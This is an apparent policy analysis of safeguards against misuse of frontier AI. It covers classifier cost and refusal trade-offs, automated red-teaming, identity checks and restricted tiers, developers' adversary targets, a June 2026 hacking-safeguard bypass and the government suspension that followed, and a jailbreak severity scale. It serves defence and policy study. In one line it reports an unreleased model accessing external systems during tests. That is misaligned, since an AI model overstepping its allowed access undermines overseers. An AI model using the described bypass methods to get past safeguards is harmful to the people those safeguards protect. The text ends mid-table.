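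The first version used two classifiers. One checked the user's request. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it, estimating after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful, so the system could stop an answer partway through. When Anthropic tried 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% worked without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. Such a test gives little evidence about how well the classifiers stop new attacks that people devise, and four entrants in the public challenge got past every question within a week.

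A classifier that sees only the answer, not the request, can miss a harmful answer written in code. The next version therefore checked the two together, which took 50% more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the compute by having a lightweight classifier check all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a stronger one. Because a false alarm from the first classifier leads only to a second check, the first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users.

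In the January 2026 version, a linear probe does the first check. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers the model already calculates while it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 FLOP per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion FLOP per token. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they stop more jailbreaks than either alone.

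| Version | Running cost (first version = 100) | Refusals per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 730 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150 | 380 |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 28 | 360 |
| Probe, then a stronger check | 3.5 | 500 |

If the top row corresponds to the 23.7% that Anthropic measured in 2025, the bottom row comes to 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports for traffic on Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the separate classifier takes the same compute to run whichever model it guards.

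The improvement in refusals is less certain. In the table, the refusal rate falls by only about a third between the first version and the last, and both versions in between refused less than the last one. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the first version to 0.05% for the January version. But the 0.38 is an increase in percentage points, not a refusal rate. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

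### Screening on a $10 billion bill

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year answering users, about a quarter of Anthropic's total compute spending at its third-quarter rate. If an average exchange costs 10 cents, that pays for 100 billion exchanges a year. A customer pays roughly 10 cents for 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the developer's own cost is presumably lower.

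| | First version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Cost per year | $2.37 billion | $100 million |
| Cost per exchange | 2.4 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Extra refusals per year | 380 million | up to 50 million |
| Labour to find one universal jailbreak | $370,000 | at least $58,000 |
| Yearly cost divided by that labour | 6,400 | at most 1,700 |

The labour figures come from the bounty tests, with labour priced at $100 an hour. The $58,000 figure is a lower bound, so the table doesn't show that the January version is easier to break.

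The developer pays to screen every query, harmless or not, every year, while an attacker pays once for a jailbreak that works until the developer repairs the weakness. Faster repairs narrow the difference only a little. If each jailbreak lasted a month, an attacker who wanted access all year would need 12 of them, which would cost about $700,000 at the lower bound, still less than 1% of the developer's bill.

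However, the same $100 million protects against every attacker at once, so dividing by the price of one attack makes the defence look worse than it is. The $100 million would be worth spending if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. The first version would have to lower that chance by about 2.4 points to be worth its cost.

Running costs also leave out the people who build the safeguards. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

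### The safety margin and who pays for it

The 0.05% refusal rate is for a filter that covers a narrow set of questions about weapons. Fable 5's filters cover much more. At launch, they acted on requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation. The system told the user and passed the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said happened in less than 5% of sessions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one counts queries and the other counts sessions, but Fable 5's filters clearly affected far more people than a filter with a 0.05% refusal rate would.

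Many of these interventions were deliberate. Anthropic sorts requests related to hacking into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.
- High-risk work that professionals also do, such as breaking into a client's network to test it.
- Lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Harmless work, such as debugging.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the top two groups. They also block much of the lower-risk group and, by mistake, some harmless work, which together form a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers unlocks something in this margin, which is unlikely to help an attacker much. Anthropic considers the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported to be this kind of jailbreak, because much weaker models could find the same software flaws.

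A filter with a wide margin catches many innocent people when dangerous requests are rare. If one session in 100,000 were dangerous, a filter that acted on 5% of sessions would interfere with about 5,000 sessions for every dangerous one.

This mostly affects security professionals and biologists. Security professionals routinely test clients' defences, and Anthropic expects to block this work until it can better identify trustworthy users. A coding test gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos scores 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 55.8%. When Fable's safeguards were triggered, an older model finished the task.

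At first, ordinary users asking about symptoms or laboratory results also lost access to the better model. In August, Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the list of permitted content with expert advice, then retrained the classifier. Careful human work on the rules therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as compute. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less from the change. Anthropic applies the same limit to scientists in its support programme. OpenAI has a similar problem and acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

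With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also cut its hacking filters' interventions per session by about 60%. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let users search for software flaws, but not write programs that exploit them. The filters may also have become more accurate, but the 60% figure doesn't show by how much.

### Attacking the model before release

In automated red-teaming, one AI system searches for ways past another's safeguards. For the first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic gave descriptions of known jailbreaks to a model without safeguards and asked it to invent new ones, including attacks that took several conversation turns. Anthropic then trained the classifiers on these attacks.

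A developer can search for weaknesses in ways that outsiders can't. It can use an attacking model that is as capable as the target and doesn't refuse, while an outsider who wants such a compliant attacker usually has to use an open-weight model that is some months behind. The developer can also read the target's weights and the classifier's exact scores, and it doesn't risk having its accounts closed. It can repair the weaknesses it finds before release.

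A developer can also afford far more attempts at an attack. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task, and could rewind or restart whenever the safeguards blocked it. At Fable 5's launch price, a turn with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 13 cents, and 400 such turns would cost $52. A million dollars, which Anthropic spends on compute about every 13 minutes, would pay for about 7.7 million turns, more than all the messages that people sent in Gray Swan's November contest.

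The large number of attempts doesn't guarantee variety. An automated attacker can miss an idea that a specialist would try early on, and repeating its usual methods won't necessarily uncover it. Fable 5 resisted the automated attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did, but most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a server. Anthropic saw no successful jailbreak on more realistic tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing.

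OpenAI also uses automated attackers. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI ran new rounds of testing with its latest automated attackers before releasing GPT-6 Astra, and checked that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer worked. The overview doesn't include the amount of compute used. Gray Swan's tests of the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed that practised attackers can still get through occasionally.

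A developer can make up for some of these blind spots by sharing its resources with people who have other ideas. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to certain models and their safeguards, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Anthropic credits testers from the American and British government institutes with materially improving its security.

### Making accounts, identities and time scarce

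The measures below work even against an attacker who can easily afford the queries. The last two columns give judgements based on the cases described earlier.

| Measure | Mainly stops | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Hobbyists and small automated searches | Criminals with stolen keys, companies with thousands of accounts |
| Monitoring across accounts | Criminals who work at high volume | States that can work slowly |
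| Identity checks | Hobbyists, lone actors with no professional record | Criminals with stolen identities, states with front companies |
| Restricted tiers | Almost everyone outside approved organisations | States with insiders or stolen logins, anyone who can wait for an open-weight equivalent |

A ban makes a long search more expensive. Having to open dozens of new accounts would discourage most hobbyists, but it is a minor expense for a company like Alibaba, which quickly replaced a pool of nearly 5,000 banned accounts. Closing an account costs someone with a stolen key nothing and locks out the rightful owner.

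Monitoring can connect accounts and requests that look harmless separately, but only if the provider keeps records long enough. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. This helps against criminals, who need steady access and tend to repeat themselves. A state team that can spread a project over a year is harder to catch, because the provider will usually have deleted its early requests before the later ones arrive.

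The record-keeping policy also put some businesses off, The Stack reports. Many banks and law firms have strict rules about who may see their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer can store the records in its own cloud account and pay for the storage. Anthropic's software searches the records for signs of misuse and sends any alerts to the customer's staff. This should work well against a thief using the customer's key, since the customer wants to catch the thief, but less well if the people receiving the alerts are involved in the misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no records kept, although Anthropic says it can't detect the most sophisticated misuse without them.

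OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This shifts the burden of refusals from other users to suspicious ones, but it doesn't protect against an attacker whose account looks ordinary.

Developers can also ask users to prove who they are. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a scheme for people who defend computer systems. It began in February 2026 with automated checks, and OpenAI later added levels for users willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. A hobbyist may not want to link a real name to a jailbreak, and a lone actor may have no professional record to show. But a criminal can buy or steal someone else's identity, and a state can set up a company that does genuine security work. At least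 one state-sponsored group has already posed as a security tester to get help from Claude.

Restricted tiers keep the most dangerous abilities away from the general public. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and at first Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. By November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI planned to reserve Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a handful of partners (Fortune, 2026).

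An attacker without approval must still either jailbreak the public model or get into an approved organisation. RAND places an insider in the same tier as a team of ten experienced professionals, so infiltration is realistic for a state and perhaps for a wealthy criminal group. The most worrying exception is a lone actor who already works in an approved laboratory, because they would pass an identity check and some of their harmful requests might look like their normal work.

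Some evidence suggests that the tiers and filters help. Of the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September, only one, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos-class models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). But the cases cover December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable was on general sale for less than three months of that period. Attackers also had little reason to work around Fable's safeguards when Claude Opus had weaker ones and was good enough for their purposes.

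A developer can also hold a model back from the public until its safeguards improve. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, offering it only to a small group of cyber defenders and operators of critical software. In June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public once it judged its new safeguards strong enough. Holding a model back keeps out everyone who would have used a public account, but the developer gives up the revenue from public sales. It doesn't stop someone who steals the weights, and an attacker can wait for another developer to release a model with similar abilities.

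## Which adversaries do developers and governments say they defend against?

For biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI both list a person or small group with a basic technical education as the first adversary. Neither company's main safety policy describes a hacking adversary in this way. This left room for disagreement in June 2026, when researchers reported a way to bypass the hacking safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and the US government restricted the model three days after its release.

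### Anthropic's targets

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in December. For each dangerous ability, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Three of its four thresholds concern human attackers.

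| Ability | Attackers named | Advice to the industry on misuse | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Individuals and fairly small teams should not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Keep or improve its existing protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers |
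| Designing new ones | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Even well-funded, well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably | Apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more kinds of request |
| Automating top-level research | Any user or team, including those backed by the strongest states, and malicious insiders | The same, plus strict controls on staff | Research into stronger security, closer monitoring of its own AI development, better red-teaming |

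The second row describes a much stronger attacker than the first. RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 million for an organised criminal operation and up to $10 million for a standard state operation, so a team with "millions of dollars" falls between the two. To count, a new weapon must also be capable of doing at least as much damage as COVID-19.

Anthropic recommends a higher standard of protection against the well-funded team than it commits to itself. Its own plan requires only that safeguards as strong as the existing ones cover more uses. Anthropic defends the difference by arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. Anthropic recommends safeguards that are hard to get past "reliably" and "sustainably", which could still allow a jailbreak that works occasionally or for only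 a few days.

ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of an earlier version of the policy, describes Anthropic's existing ASL-3 protections as a defence against misuse and theft by non-state adversaries. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* likewise says that the ASL-3 safeguards on deployed models mainly address chemical and biological threats from people with "relatively modest resources and expertise". In March 2025, Anthropic added a separate threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

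Anthropic has since tried to prepare for stronger attackers. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It hoped this would eventually help it stay ahead of state-sponsored teams. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system reached the goal in October, in a comparison with bounties on the company's biology classifiers from April to September. Hundreds of bounty hunters are a demanding benchmark, but a state team that wanted to use the model's answers would keep improving an attack long after a bounty hunter had collected the reward.

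The policy has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic restricts the policy to the most severe risks and handles other misuse through its usage rules and separate safeguards, so it did not state an adversary of this kind for the hacking filters on Fable 5.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. A model that is High in biology or chemistry can help novices create known threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's definition of a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which is close to the person in the first row of Anthropic's table. The Critical level covers, among other things, helping experts create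 a new and highly dangerous threat.

OpenAI defines its High level of hacking capability by what a model can do. According to SC Media, a model at that level could automate cyber operations from end to end, or automate the discovery and exploitation of significant software flaws. The definition applies whether the attacker is a criminal group or a state. It lets OpenAI act before it knows who the attackers are, but it doesn't specify how skilled or well funded an attacker the safeguards must withstand.

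In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework specifies slightly stronger attackers. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that could help people with low to medium resources. Its hacking threshold, like OpenAI's, specifies no attacker and depends on how much severe harm the model could add.

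The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers more choice about which adversaries to defend against. Signatories must make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning. When they test a model for dangerous abilities, they must get as much out of it as realistic misusers could. Each developer must therefore decide who those misusers are, and a developer that underestimates them will test too weakly. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI.

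These targets concern catastrophic or severe harm, so they cover little routine crime. Anthropic's hacking classifiers for Fable 5 also exclude fraud, scams and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although Anthropic blocks some of this with other classifiers. Other parts of the company are therefore mostly responsible for stopping fraudsters, who account for a large part of ordinary misuse.

### Theft of the weights

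Developers set separate targets for defending against theft, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Several refer to the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in RAND's 2024 study. The study also defines five tiers of attacker, and each security level should probably stop an operation by the corresponding tier.

| Level | Operation it should probably stop | Use in the frameworks |
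|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | None by Anthropic or Google DeepMind |
| SL2 | A lone professional with up to $10,000 | Google DeepMind, for weapons and hacking |
| SL3 | An organised criminal group or an insider, with up to $1 million | Google DeepMind, for models that greatly speed up AI research |
| SL4 | A standard state operation with up to $10 million | Anthropic's advice to the industry, for new weapons and automated research; Google DeepMind, for models that automate AI research |
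| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | None by Anthropic or Google DeepMind |

Anthropic asks for much less at its lowest threshold, where it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. At its highest, it wants developers to stop thieves backed by the strongest states, but it expects this to require security "roughly in line with" RAND's SL4. By RAND's definitions, that might not be enough, because a leading state could mount a top-priority operation with a hundred times the budget of those SL4 is designed to stop. Anthropic plans ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, which suggests it also sees this problem.

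The required level of security also depends on politics. Anthropic would set it by the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. If developers in two countries joined such a regime, they would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

Insiders are the clearest example of attackers that a policy explicitly excludes. In May 2025, Anthropic removed all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders compromised by a state, from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. But its current advice for models that automate research covers every employee, including the chief executive.

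OpenAI also treats security and misuse separately. A model rated High in biology needs security controls and, if outsiders will use it, safeguards against misuse. A model rated High in its ability to improve AI needs only security controls, according to the analysis of the framework quoted above. The EU code requires each signatory to define a security goal that covers insiders, outsiders without state backing and any other attackers it expects, so a signatory has to plan for state-backed attackers only if it expects them.

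### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Their report reached the government, which imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

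The government acted because of national security concerns about the models' hacking abilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. There was a reasonable case for caution, since by Anthropic's own account Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from anyone with an account. When a bypass turns up within days of a release, officials can't immediately know how much else it unlocks. Around the same time, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that the cyber risks of AI were months away rather than years.

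Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did not deny them this ability. The tests are good evidence that the reported answers added little to what attackers already had. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have gained by developing the technique further, though Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities.

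The two sides used different threat models. The order defined the adversary by nationality, so it covered a security firm in an allied country but not an American criminal. Anthropic asked how much an attacker of any nationality would gain over the tools already available. On that view, the bypass had reached only the filters' safety margin.

On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. In a letter to Anthropic, he reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

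How strong the safeguards had to be to satisfy the government is unclear. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought that of the old safeguards, the order must have rested on some other test or on the urgency of the moment. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

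OpenAI soon faced similar limits. On 26 June, it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and delayed the wider release at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns about hacking. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Center for AI Safety, citing the Financial Times, says the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic way to approve models.

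### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It argued that neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. The draft scores each one on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
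| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level of 0 (none, or informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, raters can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if one answer reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't fix the weakness quickly.

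The Log4Shell example shows how much the capability gain matters. Finding the flaw with a jailbroken model gets a serious rating in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find it, but level 0 today. The model does essentially the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

The companies' biology thresholds use fixed baselines instead. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives, as an example baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under a fixed baseline, an ability still counts as dangerous however many rival models acquire it, whereas a rating on the jailbreak scale falls once a rival releases a comparable model, even if attackers are causing more damage than before. The jailbreak scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to repair first,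 since repairing one model achieves little if attackers can use another, but it is less suitable for judging how much danger the industry as a whole has created.

The scale also gives more weight to expert attackers than the biology thresholds do. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and if misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if users need expertise to pick out the few answers that work. Both companies' biology thresholds begin with help for people who lack expertise.

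The bypass Amazon found would probably have rated level 0 or close to it, because other public models could produce the same results. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that would rate the bypass so low, since it first outlined the four axes on 30 June, the day before Fable 5 returned. But Amazon's participation gives the scale some credibility as a shared standard.

The draft counts human effort and skill but has no score for the attacker's compute. Suppose two jailbreaks are equally broad and equally easy to obtain, and each runs from a ready-made script and produces the same working exploit, but one uses $100 of queries and the other $1 million. They get the same rating, even though almost anyone could afford the first and the second would take the whole budget of an organised criminal operation in RAND's scheme. Raters can't lower the expensive one's rating, because they can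 only raise a provisional level.

An earlier outline from Anthropic came closer to counting compute, because it gave jailbreaks a low ease score if they needed skilled prompting and many retries. Retries take time when a person types them, but a program can make them for little money, so they are a poor measure of an attack's cost. Leaving compute out keeps the scale simple and avoids underrating an attacker who uses a stolen key and pays nothing, but the cost of an attack would still help a developer judge which adversaries could carry it out.

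### Holding back new models

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers' choices about safeguards and testing determine whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He explained that the company had found its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" and had postponed some launches until it could improve them (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

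Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which gives Anthropic time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

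The pause on releases costs Anthropic sales while rivals can keep launching models. Unlike in the June suspension, the company itself judged its classifiers inadequate, and it did so before the models reached the public. But in his explanation, Amodei ties the required standard to how capable the models are and doesn't specify whether the classifiers must stop a novice, a criminal group or a state, so outsiders can't easily tell when the classifiers will be good enough.

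Some outsiders may be able to check developers' safeguards. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Johnson describes as "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, so that developers would no longer be the only ones judging their own safeguards.

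## Which adversary should set the target for defence?

No single adversary should set the target everywhere, because the right choice depends on the kind of harm and on what else attackers can use. In the worked example below, one more unit of defence prevents the most harm when aimed at capable groups in biology and at novices in hacking. Both results can change when someone releases an open-weight model or publishes a jailbreak.

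The target is the attacker that a developer builds and tests its safeguards to stop. A developer has to choose one because bans and identity checks do little against a state, and stricter filters turn away more legitimate users. The four main proposals are the novice, the capable criminal or terrorist group, the state, and the strongest known attack, whoever carries it out.

### The novice

Far more people lack expertise than have it, and a model may give non-experts abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. For biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI both start from a non-expert adversary. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defends this choice in detail. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The paper excludes experts, who could plan an attack without a model. It also excludes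 people with no scientific training, who couldn't turn instructions into action, but it makes an exception for the nuclear domain, where an introductory course makes little difference. For biology, the two exclusions leave someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the subject.

How much novices gain from language models depends heavily on whether they work on a computer or in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting information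 that could also serve a harmful purpose.

The gain in a real laboratory was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people, mostly undergraduates, through eight weeks of tasks that model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for a harder task.

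Gupta and colleagues tested how well 527 participants could plan attacks in all four CBRN domains. The fictional attacker had $7,500 in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios. Some participants used a pre-release Amazon model and others used only the internet, and experts graded the plans without knowing which was which. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological plans met this standard, and biological plans showed the least uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and a retest found that the model no longer provided material uplift.

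These results weaken the case for letting novices set the target in biology, but most of the models tested date from 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with newer models. The company Reflection gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Kimi K3 or Reflection's own open-weight model, Beam. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure how much either model adds to ordinary research.

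One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. A median score of zero is not very reassuring if thousands of people try, because a single success could be enough. But with only ten people per group, nobody can tell whether the high score was due to the model or the person.

### The capable group

A group with some training, money and a place to work can use advice that a novice would waste. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It predicts that experts will mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), experts also expected troubleshooting support to help novices, skilled individuals and somewhat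 capable groups.

Anthropic's judgement of its own model adds some support. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemistry and biology. It still judged the model to be below its threshold for designing new weapons, though this was less clear than for earlier models.

There is much less direct evidence about groups than about novices. The large trials above tested people who mostly worked alone, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that a threat model about groups or institutions also needs studies of groups. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, prior experience of biology made no detectable difference to how much models helped with growing cells, but few participants had much experience.

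A capable group with a 1% chance of a successful attack may have a 2% chance with a model's help, and this extra percentage point may matter more than a novice's improvement from almost no chance to a slightly better one. Gupta and colleagues would object that the group could already attack without a model, so a successful attack would be little evidence of the model's effect, but this would be right only if capability were all or nothing.

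The argument also depends on whether the group has substitutes for the model. A terrorist group can't easily recruit a virologist, whereas a criminal group can buy hacking tools or hire someone who writes them. The case for letting the capable group set the target is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking.

### The state

States can do the most damage, and developers already plan for them when protecting model weights from theft. A safeguard that could stop a state would probably stop everyone else too. But a state usually has its own experts, laboratories and hackers, so a model may add little to its capabilities. It can also get around safeguards by using false companies, stolen accounts or a model of its own, so a developer might spend a great deal and only inconvenience it.

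A poor country that wants a weapon but lacks specialists could gain more from a model than a leading power could, which is why Anthropic once had a separate threshold for moderately resourced state programmes. States may also gain more as models begin to do work that few human experts can. Both are stronger reasons to restrict who can use the most capable models than to make a public filter strict enough to resist an intelligence agency, since such a filter would block many legitimate scientists.

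### The strongest known attack

If jailbreaks spread, even a weak attacker may use a strong attack, which is a reason for developers to test against the best method anyone has found. In FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Timm and colleagues come close to this by proposing that no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks they list should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They call this a floor because a model that meets it may still be insecure. The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target, which include some of the strongest published ones.

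The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 show how far this approach can go. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government acted after learning of one bypass, and its letter imposing the controls gave no details of its security concern. The company argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied that standard to every developer. Its own aim was to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and to detect the rest quickly.

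Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is sound as a general objection. The technically strongest attack may give an attacker nothing that other tools don't already offer. A workable rule has to depend on what the attack makes possible and for whom, so the other three answers become relevant again.

### A simple model of expected harm

The premises behind these answers are about numbers of people, chances of success and damage, so they can go into one formula:

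expected harm = number of actors × chance that each tries and gets past the safeguard × uplift × damage

Uplift here is the increase in an attacker's chance of success compared with their best alternative. Suppose the developer can spend another $1 million a year on measures aimed at one group, and that this stops some share of that group's successful bypasses. Then:

harm prevented = expected harm × share of bypasses stopped

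The target should be the group for which extra spending on defence prevents the most harm, which may not be the group expected to cause the most harm. The group figures in the next two tables are invented. In both tables, the extra spending stops 50% of bypasses by novices, 20% by capable groups and 2% by states, and each actor makes at most one attempt a year.

| Biological weapons (invented) | Actors | Try and get through | Uplift | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year | Deaths prevented |
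|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 100,000 | 100 | 50 |
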